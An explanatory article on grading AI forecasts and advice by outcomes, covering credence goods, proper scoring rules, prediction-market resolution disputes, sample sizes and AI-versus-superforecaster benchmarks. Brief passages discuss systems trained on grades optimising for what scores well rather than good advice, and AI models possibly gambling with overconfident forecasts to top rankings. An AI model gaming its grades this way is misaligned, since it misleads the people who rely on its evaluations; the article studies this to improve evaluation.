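# Grading AI advice and forecasts by their later outcomes

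## What waiting can reveal about an answer's quality

Grading by outcomes means judging a forecast or a piece of advice by what happens afterward. A weather service does this when it compares yesterday's forecast with today's rain. The practice also applies to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which people now ask for predictions, medical opinions, legal advice and long-range plans. Users can check some AI answers immediately, by running the code or redoing the sum. They can't immediately check an answer about whether a company will still be solvent in two years, or whether a patient should have surgery. They may learn more later, but how much depends on the kind of answer. Economists explained much of the reason half a century ago, while studying how people buy ordinary goods and repairs.

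### Search, experience and credence qualities

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, which a buyer can judge before paying, from experience qualities, which a buyer can judge only through use. Nakayama, Sutcliffe and Wan (2010), in *Has the web transformed experience goods into search goods?*, give glassware as an example of a search good, since a shopper can inspect it in the shop. Air conditioning is an experience good because the buyer has to live with the system for a while to judge it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which a buyer cannot reliably judge even after use. For example, someone who takes vitamins every day and stays well does not know whether the vitamins helped.

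AI answers have search, experience and credence qualities. A reader can see at once whether an answer is clear (a search quality), and a driver who follows a suggested route finds out whether the road is open (an experience quality). A dieter will never learn whether a suggested diet added two years to their life (a credence quality). Waiting helps a great deal in judging experience qualities but not search qualities. It is unclear how far it helps with credence qualities.

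The line between experience and credence qualities is most blurred when a quality shows only after long use. *Consumer Search and Public Policy* (Beales, Mazis and colleagues, 1980), a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission, discusses home insulation. A homeowner can live with it for years and still not know how good it is. Weather and fuel prices change from one winter to the next, which makes it hard to compare bills from before and after installation. If the insulation was already there when the owner moved in, the owner has no earlier bills to compare. A poor result may also be the fault of the installer rather than the material.

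Yet an engineer with fuel records from several hundred houses, some with the insulation and some without, could judge much about it that one homeowner cannot. Darby and Karni, as quoted by Nakayama and colleagues, say that credence goods "cannot be evaluated in normal use", which leaves room for evaluating them in other ways. A credence quality is therefore often one that would cost the person concerned too much to judge, and someone with more cases and better instruments may be able to treat it as an experience quality. Much of the work of grading AI advice is trying to turn credence qualities into experience qualities in this way.

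The buyer's own impression is a poor substitute. Nakayama and colleagues reviewed surveys in which people sorted goods and services by how well they could judge them. In one, 98 business students rated 48 items; in another, 300 undergraduates in the United States and Canada rated 42 services. Respondents placed only social work, psychotherapy and flu vaccination between experience goods, which buyers can judge after use, and credence goods, which they cannot. They rated nothing closer to pure credence. Nakayama and colleagues suspect that people find it hard to admit that they cannot judge something they have used. If so, users who have followed an AI system's advice will usually have an opinion of it, even if they cannot judge it. Beales and colleagues hold that personal experience works best for cheap things that people buy often and that carry no hidden risk to health or safety. Few of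 the questions on which people most want good advice meet those conditions.

### Needless repairs and missed ones

Waiting does not always show whether advice was good, even to a buyer who pays close attention. Emons (1997), in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, studied markets in which the seller of a treatment also decides how much of it the customer needs, as doctors, lawyers and car mechanics commonly do. If a mechanic replaces brake shoes too early, the new ones work just as they would have if the old ones had been faulty. A patient who loses a healthy appendix is as well afterwards as one who needed the operation. Neither customer will learn by waiting that the work was unnecessary. For the opposite error, failing to treat a real problem, Emons gives the example of a wisdom tooth that starts to hurt some time after a checkup. The pain does not prove that the dentist missed anything,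 because the tooth may have been in perfect condition at the time.

Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, put the asymmetry compactly: the customer can usually judge afterwards whether a service was sufficient to solve the problem, but not whether it was necessary. A simplified version of Emons's model shows how deep this goes. Suppose that a share *p* of products are faulty when they come in. A sound product goes on to work with probability *g*, and a faulty one with the lower probability *b*. The expert can tell which is which, and a repair always leaves the product sound. Let *n* be the share of sound products that the expert repairs needlessly, and *m* the share of faulty ones that the expert leaves alone. Then:

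share of products repaired = (1 − *p*)*n* + *p*(1 − *m*)

share of products that work afterwards = *g* − *pm*(*g* − *b*)

The second formula does not include *n*, the rate of needless repair. The comparison of three experts below assumes, for illustration, that 20% of products are faulty, and that a sound product has a 95% chance of working and a faulty one a 50% chance.

| Expert's policy | Products repaired | Products that work afterwards |
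|---|---|---|
| Repairs every faulty product and no sound one | 20% | 95% |
| Also repairs half of the sound products | 60% | 95% |
| Repairs only half of the faulty products | 10% | 90.5% |

If the only evidence is whether the products work, no number of customers or length of time will distinguish the honest expert from the one who repairs too much. The expert who repairs too little can be detected, but an ordinary statistical test would need roughly 500 customers of each expert to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 95% and 90.5%. A single failure is weak evidence, because even among the customers of the expert who skips half of the needed repairs, only a little over half of the failures involve a product that the expert should have repaired.

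Comparing how much treatment different people get can expose needless treatment. Emons cites a study from the Swiss canton of Ticino, where the general population had 33% more of the seven most important operations than doctors and their families. Lawyers' families had about as few as doctors' families. Surgeons may operate less readily on patients who can question the diagnosis or sue over it, but doctors and lawyers may also be healthier than average, and the figures alone don't show which explanation is right. An experiment can provide better evidence because the experimenter chooses what the expert sees. Chiu and Karni describe an experiment by Balafoutas and colleagues on taxi rides in Athens, in which drivers took significantly longer detours with passengers who had poorer information about the best route. Most passengers can check only whether they arrived, and these presumably all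 did, so that outcome would not have revealed the detours.

Paying by results does not prevent overcharging or unnecessary work either. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, imagine a garage whose customer pays only if the car runs well afterwards and cannot see what the mechanic did. The garage has no reason to skimp on a repair that the car needs, but it does have a reason to do a minor repair and bill for a major one. If the customer asks to keep the replaced parts, the garage can no longer do this, but it may carry out an unnecessary major repair when that earns more. Grading AI advice only by whether the patient recovered or the client won has the same weakness. It penalises advice to do too little but not advice to do too much, unless someone also counts the cost of the treatment and finds out what would have happened without it.

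### Forecasts and advice

The brake shoes and the appendix are cases of advice, which is a recommendation that alters what happens. A forecast is a claim about an event that the forecaster does not influence, and this difference matters for every later step. If an AI system gives a 70% chance of rain in Leeds tomorrow, its forecast does not affect whether it rains. But when a patient follows a recommendation to have an operation, nobody will ever see how the same person would have fared without it.

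Advice contains forecasts. A surgeon who recommends an operation claims, at least implicitly, that the patient will do better with it than without it, and judges that the difference is worth the pain and the cost. The comparison requires two forecasts, one for each course of action, and only the forecast for the course the patient takes can be tested. Suppose the surgeon predicts that the patient will walk unaided within six weeks of the operation, and the patient does. The forecast was correct, but the advice may still have been bad, because the patient might have walked unaided within four weeks without surgery.

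Whether an answer is a forecast or advice depends on how people respond to it as well as on its wording. A prediction that a certain bank will fail is a forecast if nobody reads it. If depositors read it and withdraw their money, it has helped cause the failure, and grading it as a plain forecast gives it too much credit. When everyone ignores a piece of advice, it has no effect, and the outcome is evidence about the course the adviser argued against.

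### From record to feedback

Grading by outcomes runs through six steps: record, wait, resolve, score, attribute and feed back. Each depends on the ones before it.

Recording an answer means storing its exact words and date, the question, and the information the system had, before anyone knows the outcome. For advice, the record also needs to show whether the user followed it, since a grader who assumes that everyone did will credit or blame the system for other people's decisions. The time between an answer and the outcome used to grade it is the feedback lag, and the period during which outcomes count towards the grade is the grading window. The grader has to choose this window, and a short one is tempting because it gives results sooner.

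Resolution means settling what happened, using criteria that the parties fixed in advance. For the rain forecast, the criterion might be at least one millimetre of rain in a named gauge between one midnight and the next. The resolver, which applies the criteria, may be a person, a mechanical rule or another AI model. Scoring turns the result into a number. For probabilities, this requires a scoring rule, a formula that compares the stated probability with what happened.

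Attributing means working out how much of the result the answer caused. A rain forecast doesn't cause the rain, so the grader only has to tell skill from luck. For advice, attributing is usually the hardest of the six steps. Feeding back means using the grades to choose between systems or to train them. At this step, the choice of what to measure can change what gets produced. Beales and colleagues give the example of shoppers who squeeze bread to check whether it is fresh. Bakers can respond by adding chemicals that keep old bread soft. Similarly, a developer who trains a system on grades should expect it to produce more of whatever earned high grades, which may not be good advice.

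Four difficulties break this chain. The first is a long wait, because the developer may have withdrawn the system that gave the answer by the time the outcome arrives. The second is confounding, which undermines attribution because something else, such as how ill the patient was to begin with, may have influenced both the advice and the result. Attribution also suffers from a missing counterfactual, since nobody observes what would have happened to the same patient under different advice. The fourth difficulty is late failure, which affects resolution because the harm appears after the grading window has closed and the answer has already received a good mark.

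### A rain forecast, an operation and a national strategy

Waiting reveals nearly everything about the quality of an AI system's rain forecasts. One dry day does not refute a forecast of 70%, but the system can issue a forecast for every town every day, and each one resolves within a day or so. After a year, a grader can take all the days on which the system gave 70% and see whether rain fell on about 70% of them. The grader can also check whether the system gave high probabilities on wet days and low ones on dry days, which a system that always repeated the yearly average would fail to do. The main thing waiting does not reveal is whether the system reasoned well, since it can reach a sound probability through bad reasoning.

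When the system recommends an operation, waiting for the outcomes helps a grader judge the advice if there are many patients. The grader learns very little from one patient, because a patient who recovers might have recovered anyway, and one who dies might have been past saving. Several hundred patients yield rates of complication and recovery. Those rates can show that the system recommends an operation that often goes wrong, but not that it recommends the operation to too many people who don't need it, since those people may also recover well. To detect unnecessary operations, the grader needs to compare these patients with similar patients who did not have the operation. The grader also has to check that the two groups really are similar, because doctors tend to operate on people whose condition differs from that of the people they send home.

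Waiting reveals very little about the quality of a long-term strategy for one country. Suppose a government asks an AI system how to prepare for the decline of its oil exports, and the system recommends thirty years of investment in manufacturing. The country can try this only once. Over thirty years several governments will amend the plan, and the price of oil, the policies of neighbouring states and luck will all affect how rich the country becomes. The few other countries that tried something similar offer only a rough comparison, because they differ in most of the ways that matter. A grader can still check the forecasts behind the strategy, such as the price of oil in five years or the number of engineers who will graduate in ten, when their dates arrive. If they fail, the case for the strategy weakens early enough for the government to reconsider. If they all come true, the government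 learns that the system predicts oil prices and graduation numbers well, but not whether a different strategy, such as investing in tourism, would have been better.

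## Recording, resolving and scoring a forecast

### From a vague remark to a gradable question

Suppose that on 1 May 2026 an investor asks an AI system about Strategy, a company best known for the bitcoin it holds, and the system replies that Strategy will very probably sell some of it soon. Nobody can grade that reply. A gradable version might read:

*Strategy will sell some of its bitcoin between 1 and 31 May 2026, New York time. Probability: 0.9, recorded at 09:00 on 1 May. The question resolves Yes if a company filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, published by 30 June, reports a sale in that period, and No otherwise. A sale counts even if the company discloses it after 31 May. A loan secured on bitcoin does not count. If a filing gives a range of dates that runs past the deadline, the question is void.*

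This version has an event, a deadline, a source of truth, a rule for unclear cases and a dated probability. Leaving out any of these can let the forecaster escape a bad grade. If nobody has defined a sale and Strategy borrows against its bitcoin instead of selling it, the system's defenders can say the forecast was right in substance. Without a deadline, the forecast can never fail, because the sale could still happen later. If the forecast says "very probably" instead of giving a number, people can read it as 60% after a failure and 95% after a success. If the probability is undated, the forecaster might have recorded it after the company announced the sale.

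If a question doesn't name a source, each side can pick the report that suits it. A named source may also close or change its methods, so the *Question checklist* for writers on the forecasting platform Metaculus asks whether a question lists fallback sources. It also asks writers to distinguish questions about what a source will announce from questions about what is true. Metaculus assumes a question is about what is true unless the writer says otherwise.

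The rule for unclear cases can change how a question resolves. Polymarket, a prediction market where traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, ran a market on whether Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May 2026. On 1 June the company disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoin, for roughly $2.5 million, between 26 and 31 May. Traders who had bet on Yes said that the sale met the deadline. Polymarket replied that confirmation from outside the time frame did not count, according to The Block's *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). After two challenges the dispute went to a final vote, and about 98.6% of the voting power backed No. The gradable version above would have resolved Yes on the same facts, so the clause about disclosure dates determines whether a forecast of 0.9 scores well or badly.

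### Who decides what happened

On Metaculus, where people submit probabilities instead of placing bets, only administrators can resolve a question. Metaculus's guide to *Question writing* forbids question authors to reserve that power for themselves. Administrators also reject most questions that would take more than about 15 minutes to resolve. At Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, an operations team checks sources named in advance, and a committee handles ambiguous cases.

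*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) describes UMA, the system Polymarket uses to resolve markets. Someone proposes an answer and puts down a bond. The answer stands if nobody disputes it within a set period of between two hours and two days. A dispute can end in a vote among holders of UMA's token, who lose some of their stake if they vote incorrectly. Because the vote itself decides which answer counts as correct, each voter has a reason to guess how the others will vote.

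Disputes over proposed answers are rare. In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, Nechepurenko (2026) reconstructed Polymarket's records and counted 1,604 disputes for 159,447 proposed answers, or about 1%. The records also included 1,549 clarifications by question creators, most of them made after the question opened and before anyone proposed an answer. A forecaster who gave a probability before such a clarification may have answered a slightly different question, so a careful grader stores each forecast with the rules in force when it was made.

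Some disputes are about the meaning of a single word. One Polymarket question, which drew over $200 million in trading, asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He then attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and traders argued over whether that was a suit. A vote resolved the question as No. Clearer wording would have helped in that case, but it may not help with disputes in general. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) gave four language models the rules of 1,098 markets, half of which had ended in dispute, and asked them to identify the disputed ones. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes arise mostly from messy events and conflicting reports, though the result may also reflect the limits of the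 models.

When a question can't be settled fairly, Metaculus resolves it as Ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it if the facts are clear but the question failed to provide for them. It scores neither kind, because two people may reasonably have read the question differently, and one of them would get a poor score through no fault of their own. Polymarket has to distribute traders' money, and can split it 50-50. Dropping void questions can exclude the events that forecasters predict worst, because a question's assumptions tend to fail when something surprising happens. A grader should at least drop the same questions for every forecaster and publish how many were dropped.

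### Language models as question writers and resolvers

Writing and resolving questions by hand is slow. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used language models for both. Their agents read 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, and drafted 14,073 questions. Other agents checked whether each draft was worth forecasting, whether readers could disagree about its outcome, and whether software could resolve it. The team kept only drafts with the top mark on all three checks and removed duplicates, which left 1,499 questions due to resolve by the end of 2025. In January 2026, three copies of an agent running Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web for the answers. They disagreed on 131 questions, and an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 settled those.

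A human expert then resolved a random 100 of the questions and found four mistakes. The agents had got two outcomes the wrong way round and had failed to annul two questions. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, but with so small a sample anything from 1.6% to 9.8% is plausible. They also estimate that 3.9% of their questions needed annulling, against about 8% historically at Metaculus. This comparison may favor the agents, because their questions all resolved within about three months, while many Metaculus questions run for years, which leaves more time for a question's assumptions to fail.

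The agents had most trouble showing that something had not happened. One question asked whether the US Treasury's sanctions office would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its list. The answer was in a database that agents had to search by filling in a form, which most did badly. The Gemini agents got the question wrong because they found no news of such additions and took this as proof that there had been none. Adding copies of the same agent does little to correct such mistakes, since the copies tend to make the same ones.

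Older models did worse. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a test by Chainlink Labs in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, resolved 1,660 Polymarket questions. It was right on 89.3% of them, compared with 98.2% for the answers people had proposed through UMA. It reached 99.7% on sports but struggled with questions about which of two events came first. Kota gave three models, GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, the same search results for 1,189 Kalshi questions. The best method of combining their votes gave 83.4% accuracy, one percentage point better than the best single model. Letting the models debate cut accuracy to about 76%, because models with correct answers switched to wrong ones that other models stated confidently.

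Kota suggests accepting a resolution automatically only when all the models agree and are confident. Such answers were 97.9% right and covered 47% of the questions. People would resolve the rest, which is slower than discarding the hard questions, but keeping only the easy ones would test forecasters on an unrepresentative set.

The right answer for a disputed market is uncertain. Wen and colleagues tested five models on 259 disputed markets, and the best one agreed with UMA's final outcome about 90% of the time. A model that read the rules more carefully than UMA's token holders did would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them.

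### Two scores and a short proof

Once a question has resolved, a scoring rule turns the forecast into a number. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

Lower is better. The logarithmic score, or log score, is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

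log score = ln *p* if the event happened, and ln(1 − *p*) if it did not

The log score is never above zero, and scores closer to zero are better. Under Polymarket's ruling, the event in the Strategy bitcoin forecast did not happen, so the forecast of 0.9 gets a Brier score of (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 and a log score of ln 0.1, about −2.30.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, event fails | Log, event happens | Log, event fails |
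|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating their true belief. For the Brier score the proof is short. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* but reports *p*. The expected score is then

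*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *p*² − 2*pq* + *q* = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term doesn't depend on the report. The squared term is zero when *p* = *q* and positive otherwise, so any dishonest report makes the expected score worse. Plain accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, lacks this property. It scores 0.51 and 0.99 the same, so exaggerating doesn't hurt a forecaster's score.

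Proper scoring rules can still rank the same forecasters differently. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 0.7 and two forecasters, one who says 0.9 and one who says 0.51. On average, the forecaster who says 0.51 does slightly better under the Brier score, while the one who says 0.9 does better under the spherical score, which is also proper.

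The Brier score also gives little credit for skill with rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 50 questions about coin-toss events and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses averages 0.125. A forecaster who knows only the 5% base rate for the rare events but does moderately well on the coin tosses averages about 0.1, which is a better score because lower is better. Anyone who wants warnings of rare events such as bank failures or epidemics should score those questions separately.

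The log score is more sensitive than the Brier score near 0 and 1, which is a weakness when the resolver makes mistakes. Suppose the resolver records 5% of outcomes incorrectly. For an event that is certain to happen, the best forecast under either score is then 0.95, because the resolver will record a Yes 95% of the time. A forecaster who says 0.999 instead loses only about 0.002 in expected Brier score, but about 0.15 in expected log score. Paleka and colleagues consider a forecaster who knows every true probability, when those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a 5% error rate, that forecaster would improve their log score by never forecasting below about 9% or above about 91%. An error rate like the one Bosse and colleagues estimated is therefore enough to reward forecasters for understating their confidence.

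### Calibrated but uninformative

A calibration test checks whether it rained on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance, and likewise for every other probability. A forecaster can pass it without knowing much, by repeating the yearly average every day. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals who will elect one of themselves pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, since one in a hundred of these forecasts comes true, but tells us nothing about who will win. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and about 0.5% to everyone else. The second forecaster is badly calibrated on this small set, because one in five of the 10% forecasts came true, but the forecast is plainly more useful. It also has a better (lower) average Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099.

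The Brier score can register this because it combines calibration with something else. Bosse and colleagues group forecasts of similar size into bins and split the score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − refinement + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the forecasts in a bin and how often those events happened. Refinement is the average squared gap between each bin's event rate and the overall event rate, so it is large when a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on the questions. About 29% of the events in their set happened, so uncertainty is 0.29 × 0.71, or about 0.21. A forecaster who said 29% every time would have no calibration error and no refinement, and would score 0.21. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a slightly larger calibration error than the smaller GPT-5 Mini (0.018 against 0.015), but a better Brier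 score (0.149 against 0.155) because its refinement was higher.

### How many outcomes a grader needs

A forecaster whose 90% forecasts come true exactly nine times in ten will still get a Brier score of 0.81, which is poor, on one such forecast in ten. An overconfident forecaster whose 90% forecasts come true only 70% of the time will get that score three times as often. If a grader starts out thinking they are equally likely to be dealing with either forecaster, one failed forecast should raise their probability that it is the overconfident one to 75%, while one successful forecast should lower it only to 44%. A single outcome is some evidence, but not enough to choose between systems.

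To compare two forecasters, a grader should give them the same questions and take the difference in their scores on each. Suppose the true gap in mean Brier score is 0.01, and the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.1. For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the gap, the number of independent questions is

*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.1 / 0.01)² = 28² = 784

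or about 780. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because the gap is squared, halving it quadruples the number.

Few contests have that many questions. Metaculus (2026) runs two-week tournaments for forecasting bots, called MiniBench. Each has about 60 questions, which software writes and resolves. On the same assumptions, 60 questions would reliably reveal only a gap of about 0.036 or more, so MiniBench can help catch a broken bot but is nearly useless for choosing between two good ones. A finding of "no significant difference" from a small set of questions is weak evidence that two forecasters are equally good. A reader commenting on *Metaculus Q4 AI Benchmarking* pointed out that a contest with a single question could have produced the same finding.

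Bosse and colleagues ran into the same limit. They tested whether breaking a question into smaller ones improved Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts, and on 500 questions the mean Brier score fell from 0.141 to 0.132. When they repeatedly resampled the questions, the new method scored better in 94.4% of the samples. They call the improvement significant, but it falls short of the usual two-sided 5% standard. Judging by these figures, the difference in score on a single question had a standard deviation of roughly 0.13. If the true gap is 0.009, a test with 80% power would have needed about 1,500 questions.

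These calculations assume independent questions, but real questions often share a cause. If questions come in groups of ten, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the required number of questions rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, from about 780 to nearly 1,500. In the extreme case that Witkowski and colleagues describe, where every event is a copy of the first, additional questions add no information. Checking that questions are worded differently does not rule out a shared cause. Bosse and colleagues had a model compare pairs of their questions, and it found no duplicates, but 121 of the 1,499 questions concerned diplomacy over the war in Gaza, and a single ceasefire could have decided many of them.

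### Finishing first by gambling

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting honestly, but a contestant who wants to finish first may do better by exaggerating. Witkowski and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance and faces one rival, who will report 0.9. If the forecaster honestly reports 0.8, they win only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. Reporting 0.95 instead raises their estimated chance of winning to 80%, because they then win if the event happens. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 basketball forecasting contest on the data science site Kaggle, explained afterwards that the winning method had included a model of what the other competitors would submit.

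The problem is worse when outcomes share a cause. Paleka and colleagues show this with a hidden fair coin. If it lands heads, each flip in a long series has a two-thirds chance of heads, and if it lands tails, a one-third chance. Nobody sees the hidden coin, so the calibrated forecast for each flip is 50%. One contestant always gives that forecast. Two others gamble on the hidden coin, one always forecasting two-thirds and the other one-third. The calibrated forecaster averages a log score of −0.69 per flip however the hidden coin lands. The gambler who guessed correctly averages −0.64 and the other −0.87, so before the hidden coin lands each gambler's expected average is −0.75, worse than the calibrated forecaster's. But one of the two gamblers must have guessed correctly, so after 100 flips each has about a 48% chance of finishing first, and the calibrated forecaster has about 4%.

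The calibrated forecaster would beat any one of the gamblers about half the time, but is less likely to beat all of them. When a developer compares dozens of AI models and keeps the top scorer, some models will probably have leaned each way on whatever the questions shared, such as the result of a presidential election. The developer then tends to pick an overconfident model that happened to be right. This can happen even if no model gambles deliberately, and Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current models do.

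If the forecasters are people, the organiser can pay each of them according to their own score, which removes the contest. If there has to be a single prize, Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner without chance can always make honesty strictly the best strategy. They propose a lottery. With *n* contestants, each scored from 0 to 1 by a proper rule such as one minus the Brier score, the chance of winning is

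1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (own score − average score of the others)

Honesty then maximises the chance of winning, even when the questions share a cause, but the best forecaster never has more than a 2/*n* chance of the prize. A second version holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most. Its chance of picking the best forecaster approaches 100% as the number of questions grows. With two contestants and the gap of 0.01 used above, however, the better one wins each lottery with a probability of only 0.505, and would need about 27,000 questions to have a 95% chance of the prize. Comparing average scores would need about 270. Honesty is also no longer guaranteed to be the best strategy if contestants think that the questions share a cause, as in the case of the hidden coin.

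A developer choosing among AI models needs to avoid mistaking luck for skill, but doesn't need to motivate the models. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, changing both the forecast date and the resolution date, so that any one election affects only one period. In the coin example, suppose there are three long periods, each with its own hidden coin. A gambler who makes a new bet in each period will beat the calibrated forecaster only by guessing all three coins correctly, a chance of one in eight. But if eight gamblers each bet on a different sequence, one of them is certain to succeed. A developer who has picked the winner from a large field should therefore test it again on a new period before trusting its score.

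## Testing AI forecasters on live and past events

A live test asks an AI forecaster about events that haven't happened yet. Nobody knows the answers, so they can't have leaked into the system's training data or search results, but the developer has to wait months for the outcomes. Testing on past events takes only hours, but it is hard to keep the system from learning how those events turned out. The most direct evidence on how AI forecasters compare with people comes from two live tests, ForecastBench and FutureEval.

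### How the live tests work

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Half are market questions from Polymarket, Metaculus and two similar platforms. One asked whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup. Software writes the other half, the dataset questions, by filling in templates with public data such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a July 2026 post by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, treats market questions as in some ways the better test of human-like skill, because they often concern one-off events. Dataset questions suit a machine that can look up long series of figures and calculate base rates.

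ForecastBench collects new questions and results every night, according to the research group Epoch AI, so an entrant's score keeps changing as events happen. A new entrant joins the main table after 50 days. A preliminary table ranks it on dataset questions alone once at least 225 of them have resolved, usually after about ten days. Luck still has a considerable effect on the main ranking at 50 days. In *The Copier Line*, an independent analysis of ForecastBench, Dominus (2026) cites an estimate from the institute that runs it that only about 70% of the top quarter on market questions keep their place after 50 days.

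In *FutureEval*, Metaculus runs the main AI models with a fixed prompt on most of its open questions, holds tournaments for bots that outside developers build, and has a hand-picked group of professional forecasters, the Pros, answer some of the same questions as the bots. In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots answered 297 questions about events up to May, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten Pros answered 99 of those questions. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that no bot could copy them, and combined the forecasts on each team, usually by taking the median. It chose ten bots for the bot team by their scores on questions the Pros did not answer, to avoid picking bots that were merely lucky on the shared questions.

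### The bots against the Pros

Metaculus compares the two teams with a head-to-head score based on the log score. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means roughly that the bots gave the actual outcome a probability of 57% when the Pros gave it 70%. With a score of −1.25, the bots would have given it 69% to the Pros' 70%. The figures below come from Metaculus and, for summer 2026, from Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026).

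| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The bots made no clear progress over the first four tournaments, but by the next comparison, in spring 2026, the gap had almost closed. Two trends that Metaculus measured would account for much of the change. The underlying models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, or roughly eight points over the nine months between the two comparisons. Developers had also become better at building the software that searches for news, runs the model several times and combines its forecasts. In autumn 2025, the top five bots with such software beat a plain bot running the same kind of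 model by 5 to 11 points.

For summer 2026, Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935. This means that if the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 93.5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 93.5% chance that they are equally good. The summer gap is closer to zero than the spring gap, but its interval in the table, calculated from the p-value, is wider, so the estimate is less precise. Either a true three-point lead for the Pros or a small lead for the bots would fit the results from both seasons.

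In spring, nine of the ten Pros each beat every individual bot, and in summer four did. Combining the bots' forecasts helps only if the bots are good. The ten-bot team scored −0.26 in summer, but Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

That same summer, AI systems finished first and second in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest that attracted over 1,100 people in the spring. An AI had never won it before, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported in September. The Cup is weaker evidence than FutureEval because it has only about fifty questions, and luck plays a large part in any such contest, as the blogger Scott Alexander points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. On 20 August people held second and third place, and the last few weeks of results lifted another AI system past both of them. de Neufville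 (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, gives those standings and compares such contests to exhibition matches, despite working with a company that enters a bot. A field of hundreds also favours overconfident forecasters, like the gamblers on the hidden coin. If the best bots and the best people are now about equally good, it is unsurprising that an AI won the Cup while four Pros finished ahead of every bot in FutureEval.

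### Level with the superforecasters

Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them on ForecastBench. For each system, the institute tested the hypothesis that it was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for the best system, from the company Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. All were well above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the institute could not rule out equal accuracy for any of them.

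The superforecasters' median forecast still ranked first overall, but Cassi's system ranked above it on market questions, the first AI to do so. On the preliminary table, which uses only dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

The evidence for parity is thin on the human side. It comes from 39 superforecasters who forecast once, on 21 July 2024, and 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026. Cassi's system answered different questions two years later, so the institute compares the two by subtracting the market's Brier score on the same questions from each one's score. Dominus reports that the superforecasters averaged 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, so they beat it by 0.0173 (95% interval 0.0016 to 0.0354), and that Cassi's system beat the market by 0.0220 on its own questions (0.0055 to 0.0403). These intervals are so wide that the comparison on market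 questions could easily miss a true gap of 0.02 in either direction.

The subtraction is fair only if the market was as hard to beat in 2026 as in 2024. Forecasters tend to do better against the market when its price is near 50%, so a different mix of prices could favour one side. Dominus adjusted for this, and the superforecasters' margin changed by only 0.0006. Traders may still have become better or worse at pricing the same kinds of question over the two years, which adjusting for price mix would not reveal.

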